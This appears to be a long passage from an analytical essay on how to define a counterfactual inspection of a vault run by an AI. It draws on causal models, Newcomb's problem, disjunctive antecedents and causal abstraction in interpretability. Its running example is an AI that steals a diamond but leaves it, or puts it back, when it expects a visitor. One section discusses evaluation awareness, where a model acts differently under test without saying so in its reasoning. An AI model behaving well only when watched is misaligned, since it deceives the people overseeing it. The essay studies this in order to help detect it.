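The difference can be large even when nobody is deceived. In an example from Hammond and colleagues, a worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm's hiring system sees that decision and chooses whether to offer a job. The worker is as likely to be hard-working as lazy, and university reduces a lazy worker's wellbeing more. If someone forces the worker to go and the hiring system doesn't know, the worker's expected wellbeing can be as low as −1.5 or as high as 3.5, depending on which of several stable pairs of policies the two had settled into. If a lottery decides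 who goes and the firm knows this, a degree is no longer a sign of hard work. The system's best policy is then to offer everyone a job, and the worker's expected wellbeing is 4.25.

We also have to specify who gets the warning. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to interventions that some agents can see and others can't. Suppose one AI runs the locks and steals the diamond, another runs the camera and loops the feed, and each behaves well if it expects a visitor. If only the lock AI knows about the visit, the visitor sees the diamond, but if only the camera AI knows, she and everyone watching the screen see an empty pedestal.

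For a trained AI, even "forewarned" has two meanings. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By this test, the process that trains an AI is usually an agent, but the resulting policy usually isn't, because it doesn't change after training. We can forewarn that fixed policy by adding a notice of the visit to its inputs, though it may not use the notice. Or we can suppose that the AI was trained in a vault with a visitor every day, which would probably have produced a different policy.

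If the AI acts partly at random, we must also choose whether to keep the random number or draw again. The AI in the earlier example consults a quantum device and takes the diamond when the number is below 0.7, or below 0.1 if it expects a visitor. On the actual day it expects nobody and the number is 0.4, so it takes the diamond. If we keep that number, an AI that expected a visitor would certainly leave the diamond. Hammond and colleagues would draw again, because they assume that an agent's random choice in one situation gives no information about its choice in another. The visitor then has a 90 per cent chance of seeing the diamond. They make this assumption for cases where we know nothing about how the agent randomises, so an owner who can read the device doesn't need it.

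### Letting the visit act through some routes only

A company's decision to send someone can affect what she sees in two ways. It puts her in front of the pedestal, and it may also alert the AI. Call the decision J, and suppose that I = J and K = J, so the visit (I) always comes with a notice (K). Under the policy A = 1 − K, J affects what she sees through I, and also through K, which affects the AI's action and then the diamond.

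Pearl's path-specific effects let us open one route and close the other. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) explains the method. We give the cause, J, a default value of 0 and a new value of 1. The new value passes along the open arrows, but a variable at the end of a closed arrow responds as if J were still 0.

| Open routes | K | A | What happens |
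|---|---|---|---|
| the visit and the notice | 1 | 0 | she sees the diamond |
| the visit only | 0 | 1 | she sees an empty pedestal |
| the notice only | 1 | 0 | the diamond is there, but nobody comes |

So the same decision gives the forewarned answer when both routes are open and the correct answer when only the visit is open. The two answers differ because, as the last row shows, a notice alone is enough to keep the diamond in the vault.

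We can also use a "nested" counterfactual to hold the AI's acts fixed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these for questions such as how often a user would click on one post if a different post had shaped their opinions. In the vault, the nested question is what the visitor would see if I = 1 but A had the value it takes when I = 0. This rules out every effect of the visit that passes through the AI, including through anything the AI could do after she arrives.

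The owner may not be able to check such an answer by experiment. Suppose a single calendar entry both brings the auditor and alerts the AI. An experimenter can add the entry or leave it out, but the calculation treats it as present for the auditor and absent for the AI. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl which implies that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect when one intermediate variable transmits influence along both an open and a closed path. The effect can still be calculated with further assumptions, which are easiest to defend in a simulation. Hiding the entry from the AI alone would solve the problem in practice, if the owner could be sure that she had hidden it.

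### Should a supposed AI break its own rule?

The argument for holding the AI's actions fixed is that the owner wants to know where the diamond is, and those actions help determine where it is. If they can change in the counterfactual, the visitor may be reporting on a pedestal that the AI treated differently from the real one.

The objection to holding the AI's actions fixed is that this can produce an AI that breaks its own policy, which is to steal the diamond unless it expects a visitor. On the actual day it expects nobody, so the theft follows the policy. But if the AI spots the guard who sets off at nine on the road, its policy is to leave the diamond alone, and with its actions held fixed it steals the diamond anyway. Someone could fairly object that this is no longer the AI that runs the vault. That would matter if the owner were asking about the AI's character or how it treats visitors.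 It matters much less for a question about the pedestal, because the visitor only has to look at what the AI actually left there.

Holding the AI's actions fixed causes more trouble when some of those actions help people see. Suppose the AI keeps a steel cover over the pedestal and lifts it whenever someone walks in to look. On a day when the AI is honest and nobody is in the room, the cover is down at noon with the diamond under it. If we hold the AI's actions fixed, a visitor at noon would see only steel, but if we let the AI react, it would lift the cover and she would see the diamond, which is the right answer.

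So there is a reason to let the AI react besides the fact that do(I=1) keeps every other equation. But the same freedom would let a different AI put the diamond back before the owner reached the pedestal. She could try to allow harmless reactions, such as lifting the cover, and block the rest. To do that, she would need to know what each reaction does, but she is using an AI because she doesn't understand the actuators.

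"The same act" is also ambiguous. The AI that left the cover down at noon was following the rule "keep the cover down while the room is empty". If the act is following that rule, the AI can lift the cover once someone is in the room and still be doing the same thing, but not if the act is keeping the cover down at noon. Which definition we use made no difference to the theft at ten, which was over before anyone could have walked in on impulse.

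Forewarning is the right treatment for some questions. An insurer who wants to know whether the vault will pass next month's announced audit should let the AI know about the audit, because it will know. The owner's question, however, concerns a day when nobody came, so a realistic visit, which the AI would probably foresee, is the wrong thing to imagine. The better the AI is at foreseeing visits, the more its conduct on visited days differs from its conduct on other days. This is a reason to imagine a surprise visit even if the AI is hardly ever surprised, though it might seem odd to build a standard on such a rare event.

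### Supposing that the AI did nothing

The inactive treatment resembles a proposal about how an AI should learn what humans want. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), an AI learns its goal from human answers while acting on what it has learned, so it can influence the answers. In the paper's main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, and adopts whichever goal the parent names. If the child knows that the mother will name banking and the father medicine, the child can choose the goal by deciding which parent to ask.

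The proposed remedy uses a counterfactual. Suppose we tell an AI to pursue whatever goal someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now. The AI could then write the goal itself. If we instead tell it to pursue the goal someone would have written had we never turned it on, a note it writes itself is not evidence of what that person would have written.

More generally, the designers choose a default policy π. Let μ be the environment, h a complete history of actions and observations, and ρ the rule that turns a history into a goal R. The goal then has the probability:

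P(R | η_π, μ) = the sum over all h of P(h | π, μ) × P(R | h, ρ)

Here η_π is the new rule. It depends on the environment instead of on what the AI did, so the AI's actual actions don't appear on the right-hand side. The AI can discover facts about μ, but it can't change the goal that those facts imply.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a penalty of 0.1 per step. The default policy was to walk straight to the mother. When both parents would have said "doctor", the ordinary agent avoided asking. Until it asked, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so it went for the money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. It scored −0.1 by the correct goal, while the counterfactual agent went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9. When the parents' answers were independent and unknown, the ordinary agent asked the father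 because he was nearer. It averaged 2.45 when judged by what the mother would have said, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

The default in this experiment was to ask the mother, not to do nothing. By choosing that default, the designers made her the authority. An owner who uses the inactive treatment makes a similar choice, even if "the AI does nothing" sounds neutral.

Removing the AI's actions from the counterfactual suits questions about preferences because we usually think of people's preferences as existing before the AI gets involved. This removes any flattery or pressure and keeps what the person wanted. But whether the diamond is in the vault depends partly on what the AI did, so removing the AI's actions also removes the theft we were asking about.

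It also creates bad incentives. The AI can't influence a goal defined this way, so it gains nothing by manipulating the people who state the goal. But if we graded the vault's AI on whether a visitor would have seen the diamond had the AI done nothing, it couldn't influence that grade either, so it would score the same for guarding the diamond as for stealing it.

The inactive treatment can be wrong in the other direction too. Suppose a robber comes on one day in twenty, whether or not there is an audit, and the AI stops him whenever it is running. On 0.5 per cent of days there is an audit and a robber, and the diamond is safe. If the AI had been inactive, nobody would have stopped the robber, so the visitor would have seen an empty pedestal. On another 4.5 per cent of days, the AI takes the diamond and a robber comes as well. The answer "an empty pedestal" is then right, but only because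 the robber would have taken the diamond if the AI had been inactive. Altogether, the inactive treatment is right on 14 per cent of days.

The contrast between preferences and facts has exceptions. An owner may want the diamond moved because the AI has honestly reported a leaking pipe, so what she would have wanted without the AI is out of date. The inactive treatment also works well for facts that the AI can't affect, such as whether it rained yesterday. The right treatment depends on whether the AI's actions are among the causes of the thing we are asking about.

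Farquhar and colleagues interpret this proposal as a path-specific method. They want to train agents that don't use certain parts of the world as a means to an end. In one of their examples, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream, and the agent could push the person into the river. The short path is worth 10 and the long one 1, so an ordinary agent pushes. Farquhar and colleagues instead evaluate each action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing is pointless and the agent takes the long path. An agent can use a supposition like this to choose a good action even when the supposition is false, but the vault's owner can't use it to find out whether somebody is in the river.

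### The AI as predictor

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor that has been right in 99 per cent of past cases put the million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that you would take only that box.

The vault has the same structure, with the AI as the predictor. The AI forecasts whether a human will inspect, and it leaves the diamond on the pedestal only if it forecasts a visit. Inspecting therefore corresponds to taking one box. In the basic model, the AI's forecast is the audit schedule. This forecast is correct on 98.2 per cent of all days but on only 85 per cent of days when someone inspects, because the AI can foresee scheduled audits but not inspections made on impulse.

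MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, use policy nodes to separate three theories about such choices. Evidential decision theory treats your act as something you have learned, and recommends one box. Causal decision theory intervenes on the act, which leaves the prediction alone, and recommends both. Functional decision theory intervenes on your policy, which the predictor has read, and recommends one box. We can apply the same three operations to the company's inspections:

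| Operation | Chance that the visitor sees a diamond |
|---|---|
| learn that someone inspected | 85 per cent |
| force an inspection, without evidence about the day | 10 per cent |
| make "always inspect" the policy, and let the AI know | 100 per cent |

The last row is the forewarned treatment. Only the middle row matches how often the diamond is actually there.

Horgan (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem*, defended one-boxing with a backtracking reading of the counterfactuals. On this reading, if you took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would be rich. If you took both, the predictor would have foreseen that and you would leave with $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better on this reading, even though your choice has no effect on what the predictor did.

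The opposing argument is that the contents are already fixed, and whatever they are, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, reports the common view that the dispute depends on a backtracking counterfactual, namely whether the prediction would have been different if you had chosen differently. If it would have been, taking one box seems rational, and if not, the argument for taking both seems to succeed. John Martin Fischer claimed that a two-boxer could accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still rely on the fixed contents, but Carlson argues that this fails.

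*Two-boxing is irrational* questions whether the reading without backtracking fits ordinary English. On that reading, if you take two boxes, the sentence "If I were to take one box, the predictor would have predicted that I would" is false, even if the predictor is never wrong. The matching sentence about two boxes is likewise false if you take one. That is hard to believe as a claim about English. Similarly, the owner of a vault whose AI foresees every visit would naturally accept that if a human had inspected, the AI would have known.

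She can accept this without changing her mind about the pedestal. A contestant who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty may well agree with Horgan that she would have been rich if she had taken only that one, but she won't conclude that it contains a million dollars. The backtracking counterfactual might be a good guide to what she should have done, but it doesn't describe what is in the box. An owner who defines "the diamond is in the vault" by that kind of counterfactual draws the kind of absurd conclusion that the contestant avoids.

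Even the evidential calculation changes once the owner has read the schedule. If she knows that no audit was scheduled and then learns that someone inspected, she can infer that the inspection was made on impulse, and the chance of a diamond drops from 85 per cent to zero. MacDermott and colleagues consider a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Your choice is then no longer evidence about the contents, so evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes. Functional decision theory still recommends taking one, because it evaluates the whole policy without taking the observation into account. The forewarned treatment also doesn't take the observation into account, since the visitor sees a diamond even though the owner has read that no audit was due.

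Intervening on the visit can be ambiguous if the AI runs a copy of whatever decides on visits. Suppose the company uses a program to choose unscheduled visits, and the AI runs the same program on the same inputs. On the actual day, both runs output "no visit". If we change only the company's run, the AI still expects nobody and the visitor finds an empty pedestal. If we suppose that the program gives a different output on those inputs, both runs change, so the AI expects the visit and the visitor sees the diamond. According to *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), causal decision theory operates on a physical fact about what the agent's body does, and functional decision theory on a logical fact about what her decision function does. The owner should specify the physical change, to the company's run alone, because the logical one forewarns the AI.

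MacDermott and colleagues also note that an experimenter measuring the causal effect of a choice would have to assign choices from outside the system, so that the predictor couldn't foresee them. Whether an owner could do that with a real AI depends on how well the AI can detect when someone is checking.

### Can current models tell when someone is checking?

A real AI wouldn't recognise every visit, and it might not act on what it recognised. Let t be the chance that it expects a visitor when one is coming, and f the chance that it expects one when nobody is. Let h be the chance that it leaves the diamond alone when it expects a visitor, and g the chance that it does so when it doesn't. With a visitor on the way, the diamond stays with probability th + (1 − t)g. With nobody coming, the probability is fh + (1 − f)g. The difference is:

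(t − f) × (h − g)

If we let the AI notice the visit, the inspection standard overstates the chance that the diamond is there by this amount. In the basic vault, t and h are 1 for an audit and f and g are 0, so the difference is as large as possible. For an impulsive visit, t is also 0 and the difference disappears. If t were 0.8, f 0.2, h 0.9 and g 0.3, the standard would overstate the chance by 36 percentage points. The AI's foresight inflates the answer only if both factors are above zero.

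When the situation is a test, researchers call the ability behind the first factor "evaluation awareness." *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examines it in six open-weight models from four families, with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The paper studies whether each model internally represents the difference between evaluation and deployment, whether it mentions that difference in its output, and whether the representation influences that output. It also compares checkpoints from successive stages of training for the Olmo3 models.

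All six models represent the difference at some of their layers. This suggests that t − f could be above zero for current models, at least where the signs of a test resemble those in the study. But a network may contain information that doesn't affect its choice of action, so this finding doesn't determine h − g. Earlier reports are also hard to combine into an estimate because, according to the paper, they used different metrics, some for what models represent and others for what they say or do about it.

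The vault case also requires a finer distinction than the one in the study. A language model may recognize that a prompt reads like an exam question without being able to work out that a guard will look in at noon today, but the vault's AI would have the schedule, the roadside camera and years of experience with the same guards. If a model can represent a test without mentioning it, the AI might leave the diamond alone because it expects a visitor, and an owner who searches its written reasoning for references to visitors could find none.

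## What counts as an inspection, and in whose model of the world?

So far, a single yes-or-no variable has represented whether a human inspected the vault. But an inspection could be a guard glancing through the door, someone touching the stone, or a jeweller testing it in a laboratory. These differ in how much they can reveal and how much warning they give the AI.

Suppose the vault door has a narrow viewing slot, and the AI can't tell when someone looks through it. Opening the door does alert the AI, which can put the diamond back within seconds. For a laboratory test, someone has to make a booking, which the AI reads at eight along with the audit schedule. On the actual day, the AI takes the diamond at ten and the question is about noon:

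| Kind of inspection | What the AI learns | What the inspector finds |
|---|---|---|
| looking through the slot | nothing | an empty pedestal |
| going in and touching the stone | the door opened at noon | the diamond |
| testing the stone in a laboratory | a booking, at eight | the diamond |

Only the most superficial inspection, a look through the slot, gives the right answer here, because more thorough inspections warn the AI. But a good replica would fool someone looking through the slot. The answer also depends on when the inspection happens. Someone who looked at nine would have seen the diamond, which was there at the time.

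The nearest-world reading doesn't settle which kind of inspection we mean. A tiny change in the passing guard's brain at 11:59 could make her look through the slot, and an equally tiny one could make her open the door. Both worlds match ours exactly until then, so they tie unless we count approximate similarity afterwards. If they tie, then on Lewis's account it is not true that she would have seen an empty pedestal. The nearest worlds don't include the laboratory test, because someone would have had to book it before eight. If we instead backtrack with a fresh draw from the prior, we weight each kind of inspection by how often people do it. The intervention do(I=1) gives an answer only if whoever built the model has already decided which kind of inspection I stands for.

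### What makes an intervention a proper one?

James Woodward set out conditions for a proper intervention in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* restates them. Pearl replaces the equation for a variable and needs no account of how the change comes about. Woodward describes a cause that produces the change, and he defines it relative to a second variable whose response we want to know. In the vault, let J be the company's decision to send someone, I the inspection and S what the inspector sees. J is a proper intervention on I with respect to S if:

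1. J alone determines whether the inspection takes place, so the schedule and the guard's impulses no longer matter.
2. J does not affect S by any route that bypasses I.
3. Nothing that causes J also affects S by a route that bypasses I.
4. J leaves all other causes of S as they were, except those on the path from J through I to S.

The encyclopedia shows why the second condition is needed with the example of a drug that does nothing by itself. Patients who take it recover faster because receiving a treatment has a placebo effect, so giving them the drug affects their recovery by a route that doesn't go through the drug. A memo announcing the inspector creates the same problem if the AI reads it.

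The third condition excludes an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure and then sets a barometer's dial to match. The dial still predicts storms, but moving it doesn't cause them. Similarly, if a manager sends an inspector only on days when she has seen an audit on the schedule, the inspector will always find the diamond, because the AI has read the same schedule. The fourth condition fails if the order that sends the inspector also switches on the vault's lights, which affect what the inspector sees. That order breaks the second condition too.

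These four conditions can all hold and the alert at the door can still mislead the owner. If opening the door is part of the inspection, then the alert, the diamond's return and the inspector's view of it all lie on the path from J through I to S. The inspector then sees a diamond that was missing a few seconds earlier. A proper intervention correctly measures the effect of the inspection on what she sees, but the owner wants to know what would have been on the pedestal without an inspection.

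She therefore needs a further condition, that the inspection has no effect on the diamond. The encyclopedia suggests defining a causal effect as the difference between the values a variable takes under two interventions. With D for whether the diamond is in the vault, the condition is:

(D under do(I=1)) − (D under do(I=0)) = 0

On the actual day, looking through the slot gives 0 − 0 = 0, which passes, while going in gives 1 − 0 = 1, which fails.

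The owner could instead treat opening the door as a separate event that happens alongside the inspection. Sending someone through the door would then violate Woodward's second and fourth conditions. Going in is unsuitable for her purpose either way, but where she draws the boundary of "inspection" determines whether it is an improper intervention or a proper one with an unwanted effect.

The encyclopedia also distinguishes two views of whether an intervention has to be possible. On the first, we can set a variable to a new value even if nothing could bring that about. On the second, the intervention can be physically impossible, but we must at least be able to describe it and work out what would follow, using a theory with some empirical basis. An inspection that isn't a look, a touch or a test fails even this requirement, because nobody could work out what the inspector would see.

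### Two kinds of cholesterol

An instruction to set a variable can leave open how to set it. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give an invented medical example. Total cholesterol consists of HDL, which prevents heart disease, and LDL, which causes it. Each is either high or low:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
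| low | low | low | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 0.3 |

A doctor who sets a patient's total cholesterol to medium gives her a 10 per cent chance of heart disease or an 80 per cent chance, depending on how he does it. In the example, 20 per cent of people have high HDL and 40 per cent have high LDL, independently of each other, and about 48 per cent of the population has heart disease. The same instruction can therefore raise or lower the risk. Observation doesn't help the doctor either, because about 61 per cent of people whose total is already medium have heart disease, which matches neither way of getting there.

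Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer the question of what setting total cholesterol to medium would do. We could report both possible results, weight them by how likely each method of setting it is, say that we can't tell, or report one number with no warning that there are others. They call the last option misleading. A randomised trial would give that kind of answer, because the drug in the trial changes HDL and LDL in its own way and the results don't show that another drug might have the opposite effect.

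In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with a chance of 0.1 if the total is low, 0.3 if medium and 0.8 if high. Either method of setting the total to medium now gives a 0.3 chance of heart disease, so the effect on heart disease is "determinate". The effect on another disease is still ambiguous, because HDL causes that disease, with a chance of 0.9 if HDL is high and 0.2 if it is low.

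"Inspection" is ambiguous in the same way as total cholesterol, because I = 1 whether someone looks, goes in or tests the stone. The original vault resembles the second version of the cholesterol example. The AI there could do nothing once a visitor was at the door, so she would have seen an empty pedestal whether she looked through a slot or went in. Inspection therefore has a determinate effect on what she sees, though not on the door's log. Once the AI can respond to the door, the effect on what she sees becomes ambiguous too.

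The company could repeat the mistake of the clinical trial. Suppose that, without the AI's knowledge, it tells its guards to "inspect the vault" at noon on randomly chosen days that have no audit. If three guards in four use the slot and the rest walk in, a quarter of the reports will mention a diamond. The owner might conclude that the diamond is there on a quarter of such days, although the AI has taken it on all of them. If more guards walk in next year, the figure will rise without any change in the AI.

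One strict response is to accept the counterfactual only if every way of carrying out the intervention gives the same result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the most natural reading of counterfactuals about interventions and notes that it differs from Lewis's. Suppose Y is 3 only when X is 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. Lewis counts "if X were between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" as true, because X is already in that range and no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. On the strict reading it is false, because other values of X in that range give a different Y.

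Suppose a guard looked through the vault's slot today and saw an empty pedestal. On Lewis's account, it is true that if a human inspected the vault, they would see an empty pedestal. On the strict reading, this is false, because a guard who walked in would have seen the diamond. Under the strict reading, the owner can't rely on an answer that depends on how the guard happened to look, but she also gets no answer about the pedestal.

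### What if Alice or Bob had inspected?

The words "a human" leave another choice open, because they cover everyone who might have come. The antecedent therefore amounts to a long list of people joined by "or". Suppose Alice always looks through the slot and Bob always opens the door. On the actual day, Alice would have seen an empty pedestal and Bob would have seen the diamond. What would the inspector have seen if Alice or Bob had inspected?

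People usually expect a sentence like this to hold for each person on the list. In *Unspecific antecedents*, Schwarz gives the example of someone saying on a hot summer day that if it had rained or snowed, the organisers would have cancelled the match. The remark seems to imply that they would have cancelled both for rain and for snow. Logicians call this inference simplification. If the inference is valid, neither "an empty pedestal" nor "the diamond" is a correct answer about Alice or Bob.

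The nearest-world account does not support simplification in general. If rain is a smaller departure from a hot day than snow, only the rainy worlds count. Likewise, if Alice is standing at the door and Bob is three hours away, the nearest world in which either inspects is one where Alice does. The answer is then "an empty pedestal", although Bob would have seen the diamond.

Ordinary usage sometimes supports the nearest-world account here. Thomas McKay and Peter van Inwagen pointed out that we can say, "If Spain had joined the Allies or the Axis, it would have joined the Axis." Nobody would infer that if Spain had joined the Allies, it would have joined the Axis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles*, defenders of the nearest-world account can accept a restricted form of simplification, which applies to an option only if it might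 have been the one that came about. The sentence about Spain rules out its joining the Allies, so the restricted form doesn't apply to that option.

Unrestricted simplification also conflicts with the principle that equivalent antecedents can be swapped. "Alice looks" is equivalent to "Alice looks after warning the AI, or Alice looks without warning it". Suppose we accept that if Alice had looked, she would have seen an empty pedestal. We can then swap antecedents and simplify to infer that she would have seen an empty pedestal if she had looked after warning the AI in time. That conclusion is false, because an AI that expects a visitor leaves the diamond alone, so we have to reject at least one of the two principles.

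### Interventions with "or"

Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, extends Pearl's account to antecedents that contain "or". On this extension, "if A or B, then C" is true exactly when C follows if we force A, if we force B, and if we force both. "Had Alice or Bob inspected, they would have seen an empty pedestal" is therefore false, because they would not have seen an empty pedestal in all three cases (Alice alone, Bob alone, and both together).

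This version keeps simplification and gives up the free swapping of equivalent antecedents. It also gives up modus ponens, the rule that lets us infer Q from "if P, then Q" and P. Briggs uses a captain and a soldier to show this, but the vault works as well. Consider three statements about the actual day:

- If the AI had taken the diamond, then even if an audit had been scheduled, the pedestal would have been empty.
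- The AI took the diamond.
- If an audit had been scheduled, the pedestal would have been empty.

On this account, the statement about both the theft and the audit is true, because forcing A to 1 cuts its link to the schedule, and adding an audit afterwards doesn't change A. The AI did take the diamond. But the last statement is false, because with the link intact the AI would have read the schedule and left the diamond alone. Forcing A to the value it already had changed nothing by itself, but it changed what follows from a further supposition.

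This is the same as the difference between holding the AI's actions fixed and letting it react. An owner who puts one supposition inside another can therefore switch between the two without noticing.

### Two switches and a light

Ciardelli, Zhang and Champollion (2018), in *Two switches in the theory of counterfactuals*, tested how people understand "or" in an antecedent. They described a hallway with a switch at each end and one light, which is on whenever the switches are in the same position. Both switches are up, so the light is on. Each participant judged one of five sentences about the hallway, plus a control sentence. The researchers collected 2,299 responses online and discarded 38 per cent, mostly because of wrong answers to the control sentence. These are the percentages for four of the sentences:

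| Supposition | Claim about the light | True | False | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| switch A was down | off | 66 | 2 | 32 |
| switch B was down | off | 65 | 3 | 32 |
| switch A or switch B was down | off | 69 | 4 | 27 |
| the switches were not both up | off | 22 | 37 | 41 |

"A or B is down" and "A and B are not both up" are true in exactly the same situations. A pretest supported this in the one case where people might disagree, when both switches are down. There, 81 per cent called the "or" sentence true and 91 per cent called the "not both up" sentence true. Yet when the sentences were put inside a counterfactual, one version got more than three times as much agreement as the other.

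The low figure is not simply due to a confusing sentence. In a follow-up test, the light was on only when both switches were up, so any other position would turn it off. There, 95 per cent of people accepted the counterfactual with "or" and 85 per cent accepted the one with "not both up". People also did not read "not both up" as "both down", because in the original hallway only 21.5 per cent agreed that the light would be on if the switches were not both up.

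These answers are a problem for any account based on the smallest change. Any nearest world in which the switches are not both up must also be a nearest world with A down or a nearest world with B down. Most participants said the light would be off in either case, so on such an account they should have said the same of "not both up". Ciardelli and colleagues propose that "or" leads people to consider each switch separately and leave the other where it is. "Not both up" leads them to treat both positions as open, so they also consider the case where both switches are down and the light is on.

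The results also count against Briggs's rule as an account of ordinary speech. The light is on when both switches are down, so the rule makes "if A or B was down, the light would be off" false, but 69 per cent of participants called it true. The rule also treats "not both up" the same as "or". The rule may still be a sensible convention for an owner who wants her answer to hold even if two inspectors arrive together.

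The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the size of the effect may depend on the exact wording, citing Romoli, Santorio and Wittenberg's *Alternatives in counterfactuals* among others. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* raises a more general objection, arguing that an antecedent often contains too little information for accounts based on interventions. For example, "A human inspected the vault" doesn't specify which equations to replace.

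We could accept this and calculate a probability. Rosella and Sprenger (2023), in *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents*, take a weighted average over the altered models that make the antecedent true. If we give equal weight to Alice visiting alone, Bob visiting alone and both visiting together, the chance of a diamond is two-thirds, because the diamond returns whenever Bob opens the door, with or without Alice. If we leave out the joint visit, the chance is one half. Both numbers depend on how likely we think each visit is, and the pedestal is empty whichever weights we use.

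The owner learns more by asking about Alice and Bob separately than by averaging over them, because an average would hide any disagreement. If Alice would have seen an empty pedestal at the same moment that Bob would have seen the diamond, and both can see properly, then at least one of their visits would have affected the diamond.

### How do we put the inspection into the AI's model?

Even a question about Alice alone uses human concepts. The AI's predictor may have no variables for Alice, looking or doors. It may only track what is at each point in space, as in the example from Christiano and colleagues. Their direct translator converts the AI's concepts into ours, but for a counterfactual we must also translate "Alice looks through the slot" into a change in the AI's variables.

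The second direction is harder because, although any full list of what is at each point determines whether someone is at the slot, a vast number of such lists are compatible with "someone is at the slot". The person might be tall or short, might have arrived on foot, and might lean on the door and set off a sensor. This is the same ambiguity as in "set total cholesterol to medium", but on a much larger scale.

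The theory of causal abstraction says when a coarse causal model is faithful to a detailed one. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, introduced a condition for this. Let τ translate states of the detailed model X into states of the coarse model Y, and let ω translate interventions on X into interventions on Y. The translation is "exact" if, for every permitted intervention i:

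distribution of τ(X) after i = distribution of Y after ω(i)

Intervening in the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) summarises this as the requirement that interventions and transformations commute. The translation ω must also preserve order, so if one detailed intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation.

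The cholesterol example shows how the condition can hold or fail. The detailed model contains HDL and LDL, while the coarse one contains only their total. When heart disease depends only on the total, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 chance of heart disease, which the coarse model can reproduce. In the original version, they give chances of 0.1 and 0.8, and no single number in a coarse model can match both.

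Now suppose the AI's model contains L, which is 1 when something blocks the light at the slot, and W, which is 1 when there is extra weight on the vault floor. It has nothing that corresponds directly to I. The owner decides that an inspection is taking place whenever L or W is 1. On a day with no audit, the results are:

| Intervention in the AI's model | What happens there | Translated into the owner's terms |
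|---|---|---|
| L = 1, W = 0 | no alert, and the pedestal stays empty | an inspection, and no diamond seen |
| L = 0, W = 1 | an alert, and the AI returns the diamond | an inspection, and a diamond seen |

Both interventions translate to do(I=1), but the owner's model can give only one result for do(I=1) on such a day, so the condition fails. She can fix this by splitting I into two variables, "someone looks" and "someone goes in". Or she can keep I and allow only the intervention on L, as long as she remembers that "inspection" now means a look through the slot.

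### Is the condition strict enough?

An exact translation may still give the wrong answer about a particular day. The condition for exactness compares probabilities after interventions, and Rubenstein and colleagues leave counterfactual reasoning to later work. Two models can agree on all those probabilities and still disagree about what would have happened on one day, as the two models of the party did about whether Bob would have come if Ann had. An owner asking about last Tuesday needs the two routes to agree for each setting of the background conditions, not just on average.

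Rubenstein and colleagues also give no criterion for choosing between several exact translations. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern criticise their definition and propose alternatives in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). A survey, *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), describes these as a series of progressively more restrictive definitions.

The choice of translation matters in practice because researchers use causal abstraction to study neural networks. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes it as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour through its internal workings. The aim is to avoid "just-so" stories that sound plausible but have nothing to do with those workings. Networks usually spread a concept over many neurons, so researchers have to search for the pattern of activity that corresponds to, say, "someone is at the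 slot". They can then change that pattern and check whether the network's output changes as the human model predicts.

A powerful enough search will find a match between a network and an algorithm even if the network doesn't follow that algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the map may be as complex as we like. Passing the test then provides no information about the network. Similarly, someone writing a code book with a separate entry for every state of the network could choose the entries so that the network appears to follow her favourite algorithm, but the match would come from the code book rather than the network.

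One response is to allow only simple maps. Most interpretability research already uses linear ones, on the hypothesis that networks represent features linearly. Sutter and colleagues point out that this restriction is an assumption about how networks encode information, not part of the definition of causal abstraction. Without it, we have no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy. The result therefore doesn't refute findings made with a simple map, but how much those findings show depends on whether the assumption is true of the network in question.

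In the vault example, an overly flexible map could reintroduce the human simulator. Suppose the owner searches for a map that translates "Alice looks through the slot" and reproduces the owner's predictions on days she understands well. If the map is flexible enough, it could learn to compute what the owner expects Alice to see, without using what the predictor has computed about the diamond. It would then pass on the familiar days but fail on a day with a theft the owner doesn't suspect.

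### What should the owner write down?

An adequate description of the inspection might read: "At noon on Tuesday, Alice, who is already outside the door, looks through the slot at the pedestal for ten seconds in normal light. The door stays shut. Nobody books or announces the visit. Until she has finished looking, the AI receives the same signals it actually received." This specifies who inspects, how and when, and rules out any effect her visit could have on the diamond through the AI.

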